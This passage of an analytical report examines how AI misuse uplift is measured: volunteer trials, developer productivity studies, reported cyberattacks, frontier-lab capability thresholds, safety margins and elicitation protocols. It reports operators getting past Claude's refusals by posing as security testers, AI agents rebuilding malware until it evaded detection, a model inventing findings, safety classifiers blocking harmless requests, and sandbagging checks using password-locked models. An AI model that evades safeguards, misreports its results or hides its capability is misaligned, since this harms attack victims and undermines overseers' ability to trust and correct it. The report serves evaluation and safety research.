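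Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted work as equivalent to instruction from an expert, depending on the type of weapon. But the study found what it called material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can give excellent instructions without adding much to what a search engine provides. After the developer added safeguards, a repeat of the tests found no material uplift in any field.

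The study counted uplift as material only if the model improved both new and existing plans. To measure the effect on existing plans, one group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so part of any improvement could have come from the extra day's work. The study could also have understated uplift, because it used a strict correction for multiple comparisons, which Vaccaro and colleagues warn can hide real risks.

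The choice of comparison group also determines what a trial can show. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan involving a dangerous virus, using either a pre-release version of Beam or the existing model Kimi K3. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models people can already get. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, and the report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The comparison can't establish that, because the groups would also perform similarly if both models helped a great deal. To measure the uplift from either model, the trial would have needed a group without AI.

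### Software developers with and without AI

Researchers can't let volunteers do real harmful work, but they can study people doing their jobs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of this kind, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from large software projects they already knew well. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

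The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After finishing, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the measured slowdown is out of date. But their mistaken impression is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, including attackers' estimates.

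METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning programmers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new programmers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, and both intervals include zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others had trouble recording their hours because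 they did unrelated work while an AI agent was running.

Holding back tasks from a trial can make it underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has 90 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time needed for 30 of them and doesn't affect the rest. Over all 90 tasks, AI saves about 17% of the time. If the programmer holds back 15 of the 30 tasks that AI speeds up, the saving on the remaining 75 is only 10%. If the programmer holds back all 30, the measured saving is zero.

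A reanalysis of the data fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates an average speedup of 6%, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks AI probably sped up these programmers more than its estimates show, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much.

Misusers also choose what to use AI for, so an average over all the steps of an attack may understate how much they gain.

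### The elicitation gap in a trial with people

A trial measures what its participants got out of a model, and they might have got more with more practice, more time or better tools. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the AI alone, which gives a rough idea of how much participants missed. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored 25% on a set of molecular biology questions, while the best model alone scored 49%. The novices would have nearly doubled their score by copying that model's answers, though they couldn't have known in advance which model was best. But on Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, so people can also get more out of models than a standard test does.

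The gap is harder to estimate for the laboratory tasks, because no model could do them alone. Many participants seem to have used the models lightly. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Even the heaviest user used only about 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than the smallest budget the AI Security Institute uses for a single hacking run. The counts aren't fully comparable, because a hacking agent rereads its own record at every step. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

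All participants received four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. Training everyone, including the comparison group, keeps the effect of the training separate from the effect of the model. In interviews for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, most experts thought participants in trials that measure maximum capability should have such training or already know the tools. Some pointed out that participants may use AI too little or rely on it too much.

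People who resemble real misusers are hard to recruit, and a truly representative sample is probably impossible, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). A student paid by the hour may give up sooner than someone with a strong motive. Most trials also study individuals, although some threats come from groups. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone actors would gain mostly information and help with problems, while organised groups can combine that information with skills and equipment. States may gain relatively less because they are already capable, but a modest improvement to a large programme could matter more.

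Safeguards also affect the result. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, so their trial better reflects what someone who had bypassed those protections could do. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of having trouble with safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because the participants were answering test questions, and safeguards might block more requests that openly mention a weapon. Newer models may also be more restrictive. According to WDBO, Anthropic has added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict biological research that could also help to make weapons.

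By the time a trial appears in print, better models are usually available. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them, but GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended, and the results came out six months later. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a novice with a model from December 2026 would do equally badly. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running full trials only as occasional checks. This would save time, but researchers would need many comparable trials to fit a predictive formula. The laboratory results also suggest that benchmark scores predict performance in physical work poorly.

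Other features of a trial make the task easier than in real life. The laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A real misuser would have to arrange all this without attracting attention. So an uplift trial can overstate how many people would succeed even if it understates how much the model could help them.

### What reported misuse can prove

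Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real cyberattack by a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code and directed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

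Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps. The operators got around Claude's refusals by pretending to work for a cybersecurity firm testing a client's defences. They had to check Claude's results because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Most tests of models working alone would not measure the effect of this division of labour, in which a few minutes of human judgement could correct hours of automated work.

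The case shows that a well-resourced group could use a model available in 2025 to break into important organisations with little human effort. But the share of the work that the AI did doesn't measure its uplift. If the group could have broken into the same organisations with more staff, the model saved labour without adding any successes. Measuring the uplift would require knowing how similar groups did against similar targets without AI.

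Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. A Russian-speaking espionage operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the operator's tools, AI agents rebuilt them until they escaped detection. In another case, suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. The attackers in the hacking cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

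Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. It judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but has no comparison group. Some of its examples also involve attackers who were already capable. ShinyHunters was known for large data thefts, and the Russian operator appears to belong to an established espionage effort. The cases of lone individuals fit the conclusion better, but the report doesn't measure what those people could have done without AI. The programmers in METR's study misjudged how AI affected their own work, and an outside investigator has even less to compare an attack with.

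Nobody can calculate a success rate from such cases either without knowing the number of attempts. Five successful break-ins could come from 30 attempts, a success rate of 17%, or from 3,000, a rate of less than 0.2%. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases that are not typical misuse. When a company stops an operation early, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, which is a particular problem for attempts to misuse biology.

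In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used AI to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second.

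That rise suggests misuse became more serious, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for part of it. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may not represent all banned accounts. Their score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, but it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

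Most of these details come from Anthropic, which sells the model. It has the logs, so it is best placed to report what happened, but it also has commercial reasons to show that its models are powerful and that its safeguards work. Some claims come from the attackers, who may exaggerate to frighten victims into paying. Outside confirmation is therefore valuable where it exists. For example, Microsoft had separately published an account of one method the Russian operator used.

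A developer also sees only what happens on its own service. A group that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no record with any AI company. As open models improve, the published cases may therefore cover a shrinking share of real misuse.

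## Why real-world thresholds are hard to define

Reports of misuse arrive after the harm, and trials with volunteers take months. Developers therefore decide on safeguards mostly by comparing each new model with capability thresholds they wrote earlier. Under the current definitions, two evaluators with the same evidence would often disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Better wording would solve only part of the problem, because the details that make a threshold easy to test also narrow the range of attackers and attacks it covers.

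### What the current definitions leave open

The table compares six thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models.

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Not stated | "significantly help" |
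| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | "low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google, cyberattacks | Not stated | No generative AI | "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
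| Anthropic, AI research | Anthropic itself | The fastest sustained progress without much help from AI | Twice the rate of progress |
| Google, AI research | Not stated | "historical rates" | Progress "substantially accelerating" |

None of the four weapons and cyberattack thresholds gives a success rate or a period. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of building a weapon from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. One evaluator could call a tenfold increase significant help, and another could point out that the novice will still almost certainly fail. Google's phrase "expected harm" offers a way to decide, at least in principle:

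**added harm per year = attempts per year × added chance of success × damage per success**

If each success kills a million people, the model adds about 4,500 expected deaths a year with 50 attempts a year, but only 9 with one attempt every ten years. Evaluators cannot determine from tests of the model how many people will try.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. To decide whether a model has reached a level, Google compares it with a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. Suppose novices succeed at a task 2% of the time without AI, 10% of the time with models already on the market and 11% of the time with a new model. The new model's uplift is 9 points by the first comparison and 1 point by the second. The second comparison is the right one for estimating what a single release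 adds, but if every developer relies on it, the total danger can grow substantially through releases that each seem to add a negligible amount.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons avoids this by fixing the baseline at the AI models of 2023. That baseline will get harder to measure against, because the published science, the available equipment and people's skills keep changing.

Definitions also differ on safeguards. Google's levels describe what a model could do without them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level is not deployed until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model at the Critical level also requires safeguards during development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the main categories are biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement, and the framework did not specify the responses to Critical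 capabilities. The word "sufficiently" doesn't specify how much risk may remain or from which users, though a thief who has the weights faces very different safeguards from an ordinary subscriber.

### From a feared harm to a pass mark

To turn a fear into a test result, a developer has to work through a chain:

**feared harm → capability threshold → proxy task → pass mark**

Google sets thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defining the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. This assumes that those ways include the one an attacker will choose. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case disputed a similar assumption, arguing that severe harm does not necessarily require stealth.

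Evaluators then replace the harm with a safe proxy task, such as questions about laboratory work. They assume that anyone who could cause the harm with the model's help would need the ability the task measures. Batalis suggests asking of every such test, "What did we actually measure?" and then which claims the measurement supports. Someone who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list whose other options are London, Paris and Rome. Likewise, a high score on multiple-choice biology questions shows that a model can recognise correct answers, but not that it can produce them without a list of options, as it would have to when helping a novice in a laboratory.

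Batalis's laboratory example shows that an accurate measurement can still leave the cause unclear. If treated cells contain less of a protein, they may be making less of it or breaking it down faster, and only a further experiment can distinguish the two. Batalis doesn't count this against AI tests. Evaluators who know what a result leaves unexplained can use that to choose the next test.

The last step, setting a pass mark for the task, usually has the least evidence behind it. A developer who sets the mark at 50% because experts average 50% on the same questions is assuming that a model becomes dangerous when it matches experts. But novices might become dangerous with a model that scores 30% if it can answer the few questions that used to stop them, or still fail with one that scores 90% because they lack the manual skill. To base the pass mark on evidence, researchers would need to measure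 uplift for many models with different scores, but the few published trials used different tasks and reached very different results.

These uncertainties compound. If an evaluator is 80% confident in each of the three links, and the links are independent, the chance that all three hold is 51%. If a link fails, the final judgement may still be right, since a model can be harmless for reasons the test didn't cover, but the test then gives little support for that judgement.

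Anthropic has largely stopped setting pass marks in advance. It acknowledges in its policy that it cannot "give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets evaluators drop a test that has become too easy. But Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment. A developer that wants to release a model can also adapt its argument more easily than a preset pass mark.

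### Adding a safety margin

Where a pass mark exists, a developer can allow for what the test missed by adding a safety margin to the score:

**act if measured score + safety margin ≥ pass mark**

Suppose a model scores 42% and the threshold for strengthening safeguards is 50%. If the developer adds a margin of 5 points to the score, the total is 47% and it takes no further action. If it adds 10 points, the total is 52% and it has to strengthen its safeguards. Any margin of 8 points or more leads to action, so the decision here depends on the margin the developer chooses.

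A margin has to cover at least three things, one of which is chance. If the test has 100 independent tasks and the model tries each once, a score of 42% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 52%. Chance alone could therefore account for nearly all of a 10-point margin.

The margin also has to cover gains from better elicitation, which have varied widely. METR's better scaffold added 8 points in 2024, a gain that was not statistically significant, while Project Naptime added 69 points on one hacking test. With a 69-point margin, even a model that scored zero would exceed a 50% pass mark. A developer could choose a sensible figure between these extremes if it could compare many models' original test scores with the best results others later got from the same models on the same dangerous tasks. Such comparisons are rare, partly because evaluators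 usually move on to newer models.

Finally, the model or its successors may improve before the next test. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If scores rise by 1 point a month, testing every three months requires 3 points of margin for growth, and testing every six months requires 6. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. This probably reduced the margin it needed for elicitation but increased the margin for growth.

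Anthropic also disclosed at the time that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish its policy's buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. It could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques, so it relied on past observations and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then rising fairly smoothly with scale. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as keeping the best of several answers.

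Google has said it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes its buffer too small. It may also change an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but outsiders who learn that a model crossed an alert threshold can't infer that Google strengthened any safeguards.

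### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

A test stops providing reassurance when the model does too well on it. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, hoping to find an upper bound on the model's capabilities quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not set a bound without writing more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models, information from Anthropic and the model's poor choices in a more open-ended research task.

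Anthropic had described a similar difficulty in February. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its then-current AI-research threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it wanted. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its evidence on automated research included a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the breadth and framing of its questions.

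Acting in spite of a verdict of "probably not" makes sense when the two possible mistakes have unequal costs. Let q be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, F the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and M the cost of lacking safeguards that were needed. If safeguards fully prevent the harm, acting carries an expected cost of unnecessary safeguards of (1 − q) × F, and not acting carries an expected cost of q × M. The developer should therefore act if

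**q > F / (F + M)**

If missing a danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever q, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1%. At q = 5%, safeguards are justified even though the model is very probably harmless.

Timing strengthens the argument because safeguards take months to build, and a developer can relax them later if they prove unnecessary but can't recall stolen weights. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its biology safeguards as its models approached the High threshold.

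Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any capable model, because a model that fails a test might still succeed with a future elicitation method. Developers therefore need to say how much doubt is enough to reach the threshold. One solution is to set a low threshold and require only a modest response when a model reaches it. Google has a level for models whose stealth and situational awareness mean that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It periodically assesses the risk from models that reach this level, and adds further safeguards only if it finds the risk unacceptable.

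Anthropic's recent decisions about biology thresholds still required much judgement. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, placed the model above the threshold for known weapons and, "with some uncertainty", below the one for novel weapons. Anthropic kept the previous Fable model's biological safeguards and gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos, the more permissive version. In November, it placed a new model, Mythos 5.2, below the novel-weapons threshold too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

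The threshold has also changed. In February, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons, which now depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts. A stronger model could therefore fall below the new threshold even though a weaker one had come uncomfortably close to the old one, so the later verdicts don't show that the danger Anthropic described in February has receded.

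### Anthropic's AI-research threshold

A model crosses Anthropic's AI-research threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if progress speeds up enough to meet three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

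Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

In April 2026, Anthropic had to clarify that its threshold referred to doubling progress, which is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better algorithms require experiments as well as labour, so in a simple model where both matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which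 brings Cotra's very uncertain estimate to about ten times. An evaluator who misread the threshold as a doubling of productivity would declare it crossed much too early.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. With a factor of 1.97 and a cutoff of 2, a 2% safety margin would have reversed the decision.

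METR did this review as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They compared recent progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The index in the table is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

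| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The index result depends on which models the analysis includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR says the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

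METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase above the old rate, AI alone would have multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). On this estimate, AI would not have met a threshold that required it to double the rate by itself. Anthropic's wording requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so the same evidence comes much closer to meeting it.

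METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than the index alone would justify, because METR saw this evidence, but readers can't check how METR interpreted it and have to trust its judgement.

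On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, its documentation for Mythos 5.2 had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation covers a single model while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. METR (2026) also considered Mythos 5.2 unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, went further than Anthropic and argued that observed progress had already crossed the threshold.

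The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Anthropic's decision is good evidence that it takes its own forecasts seriously, but outsiders can't tell whether another developer with the same data would have made the same decision.

### Precaution or demonstrated harm

Anthropic's threshold includes the word "expect", so the company could act on a forecast. Google's AI-research acceleration level applies only once a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially. The difference reflects a wider dispute over whether a developer should respond to a capability it has good reason to fear or wait for evidence of its effects.

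The main argument for acting early is that the evidence arrives late. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over, and Anthropic warned in its filing that it might identify an acceleration only afterwards, as had happened before. Some harms also give no useful warning. Many small thefts may precede a very large cyberattack, but the first successful attack with an engineered virus could be the catastrophe itself, and a threshold that required demonstrated harm would be met too late to prevent it.

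Acting early has drawbacks, however. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 what it calls a "wider safety margin" against cyber misuse, and acknowledges that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests. Some of those requests may come from people trying to fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. Stricter protection of model weights can also slow research. Google judges that security above its recommended level for cyber-capable models is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated defences and social adaptation can limit the damage from a theft. Frequent false alarms may also lead developers to treat thresholds as obstacles to get around.

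Forecasts can be wrong in either direction. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's later estimate. Waiting for observed effects at least gives outsiders something to examine, but that is a weaker reason to wait when the developer redacts those observations too.

Whether a developer should wait for evidence from use or act early depends on how quickly the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. If the damage would be slow, visible and repairable, the developer can reasonably wait and then tighten its safeguards. Google reasons similarly about harmful manipulation, citing the slower pace of harm and the possibility of social defences as reasons against costly security. Waiting is much harder to defend for biological weapons and self-accelerating AI research, because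 the damage could spread faster than anyone could respond. A developer that acts early should still state a probability or forecast that others can later compare with what happened.

The value of a precautionary threshold also depends on what the developer must do once it is crossed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its plans for the AI-research threshold include comprehensive logs of critical development work, ambitious security projects and systematic alignment tests of its models.

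Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders still see the change as a broken promise. The competitive argument is serious, but it is strongest when several companies are close to the same dangerous capability, which is also when a pause could matter most.

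## Evaluation designs that reduce the distortion

Developers' commitments to act when a model crosses a threshold depend on someone measuring whether it has. No single test can combine the generous conditions needed to find a model's limits with the constraints of a real attack. But evaluators can choose their test conditions deliberately, vary them and report how the results change, though this takes more work than running a benchmark once.

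### METR's guidelines

METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures into spurious ones, real ones and tradeoffs. They describe a longer procedure for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without requiring the evaluator to do all of it. METR (2024) designed the surrounding protocol for risks from models that act autonomously, but expected the elicitation advice to help with any capability test.

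The evaluator first trains the model at least to follow instructions and use tools, and puts it in the best available scaffold. The evaluator then runs the model on the development tasks, reads the failures, fixes the main causes and runs it again. This repeats until no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has dealt with every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five biggest. The model attempts the test tasks only after this process ends. The evaluator fixes spurious failures so that a trivial fault doesn't hide an ability, and keeps the test tasks separate to avoid tuning the scaffold to them.

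Evaluators have a lot of discretion in making these repairs. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks. Of the 60 failures, 14 are spurious because the model stopped to ask for confirmation from a user who wasn't there, 10 are tradeoffs because it checked every step so carefully that it ran out of tokens, and 36 occurred because it misunderstood the problem. If the evaluator fixes the prompt and reruns the 14 spurious failures, and the model solves 7 of them, the score is 47%. METR also allows evaluators to count spurious failures as successes without a rerun, which gives 54%, and to count tradeoffs as successes too, which gives 64%. Rerunning seems better when there is time, because a model that gets past one fault may fail for another reason.

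METR wants an outsider to be able to check the evaluator's choices. The evaluator summarizes every failed test run, and a reviewer confirms from the transcripts that each remaining failure was real, a tradeoff, or something the evaluator had tried to fix. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the scaffold fits only the development tasks, and failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. METR treats a score that falls after the evaluator excludes or repeats some runs as evidence of gaming, since a developer might want a low score. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, and perhaps on a password-locked one, which should score the same with and without the password.

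METR had not yet run a full evaluation with the guidelines when it published them, so there is little evidence for the procedure as a whole. There is better evidence for its parts, since repairing one faulty scaffold and re-scoring wrongly rejected answers both changed METR's later results. METR's *Resources* describes this level of elicitation as labour-intensive and estimates that a small, experienced team could do it within a month. Outside evaluators often get less time. METR had ten days with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and could not resolve the model's spurious failures or confidently set an upper bound on its abilities.

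### Elicitation as an experiment

The UK AI Security Institute's protocol covers how to tell whether a change to a prompt or scaffold has helped, the step that METR's guidelines leave most open. It treats each change as an experiment. The researchers establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the result and run a small pilot. They check that no test answers have leaked into the tuning material and that the tuning tasks resemble the test tasks. Afterwards they report the changes that failed as well as those that worked.

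The baseline has to be a scaffold that works properly, or fixing a bug will look like a powerful new technique. A pilot can reveal that the tasks are too hard to show any effect, which was the problem in the laboratory trial where only about 6% of novices finished the core tasks. Reporting failed attempts helps readers judge whether a success was due to chance. If researchers try ten useless prompts and test each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to work.

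Preregistration, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, lets outsiders see such omissions. Starace, for example, had to report that a registered prediction failed on the harder questions. Researchers can also use the plan to decide rules in advance, such as how to count the runs that a software error disrupted in that study. Such a rule is more credible when the researcher writes it before knowing which result it favours.

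Elicitation is harder to preregister than an ordinary experiment because evaluators have to respond to failures they did not foresee. The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats its advice on the creative parts as evolving norms. A workable compromise would be to register only a time limit and a stopping rule for the development tasks, but a full analysis plan for the test tasks. Evaluators would lose little except flexibility. If the subject is dangerous, they could file the plan with a trusted institution instead of publishing it.

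### A low score and a high score

An evaluator who can run only two conditions should probably choose two extremes. The low condition is the model as an ordinary customer gets it, with safeguards on, a plain scaffold and one attempt. The high condition is the most capable version the evaluator can build, with no refusals, a tuned scaffold, fine-tuning, a large token budget and several attempts. Both conditions use the same tasks.

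Suppose two models both score 45% in the high condition, but one scores 40% in the low condition and the other 5%. Almost anyone can get the first model to do these tasks, so the developer can't rely on attackers lacking skill. The second is dangerous mainly in the hands of people who can remove its safeguards or build a better scaffold, and protecting its weights helps more. A report that gave only the 45% would make the two models look equally dangerous.

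The second model may have scored 5% because it refused or because its scaffold gave it too little help. A third condition, which uses the plain scaffold with refusals removed, separates these two effects. If the score rises to 42%, the safeguards account for nearly all of the reduction in the score, and anyone who gets past them immediately has most of the capability.

Neither score is a true limit. A state might get better results than the high condition, and a fault in the plain scaffold could push the low score below what any real user would get. More elaborate scaffolds can also lower scores, as one that made Claude Haiku 4.5 plan first did. Project Naptime's results in effect give a low and a high score for one model on one test, 2% with a bare prompt and 71% with tools. Nearly all the work goes into the high condition, so an evaluator who has already run it can easily add the low one.

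### Several scaffolds and several budgets

Testing in more than one scaffold corrects the error of treating a model's fit with one scaffold as a fact about the model. The formula for ranking reliability given earlier extends to several scaffolds. With unlimited tasks and n scaffolds,

**reliability of a model ranking = M / (M + S/n)**

where M again reflects lasting differences between models, and S how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. On the web-browsing benchmark where the reliability was about 0.15 with one scaffold, five scaffolds would raise it to about 0.47 and ten to 0.64. On the scientific-code benchmark that started at 0.85, two scaffolds would be enough for 0.92. These estimates inherit the wide margins of the original data, but they suggest that the right number of scaffolds differs greatly between tests.

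Hardy and colleagues recommend identifying the largest source of uncertainty before adding more runs. They project that allocating tests accordingly could cut costs by up to 83%. In their data, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Spreading tasks this way is of little use for assessing a specific danger, because an evaluator learns little about hacking from customer-service tasks.

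A danger assessment should report every scaffold's score. Picking the highest score favors lucky results, so that score is a sensible estimate of the model's ceiling only after the scaffold is rerun on fresh tasks. It's also useful to count the tasks that the model solved in at least one scaffold. To distinguish real differences between scaffolds from luck, the evaluator can compare, for example, five runs in each of three scaffolds with fifteen runs in one. If the model solves clearly more tasks across the three scaffolds, the single scaffold understated its ability.

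An evaluator can report results at several token budgets with almost no extra work, because one long run already records how many tokens had been used at each success, which gives the score at every smaller budget. This doesn't work for a model that is told its budget and plans around it. Such a model might take a quick route with 2 million tokens and a thorough one with 50 million, so the evaluator should also do a few runs with the smaller limit in place.

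Computing costs for hacking tests are modest. The AI Security Institute's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that rate, ten runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100, and doing this with three scaffolds would cost about $21,000. Building the scaffolds and reading the transcripts probably cost more than the computing.

### Obstacles added one at a time

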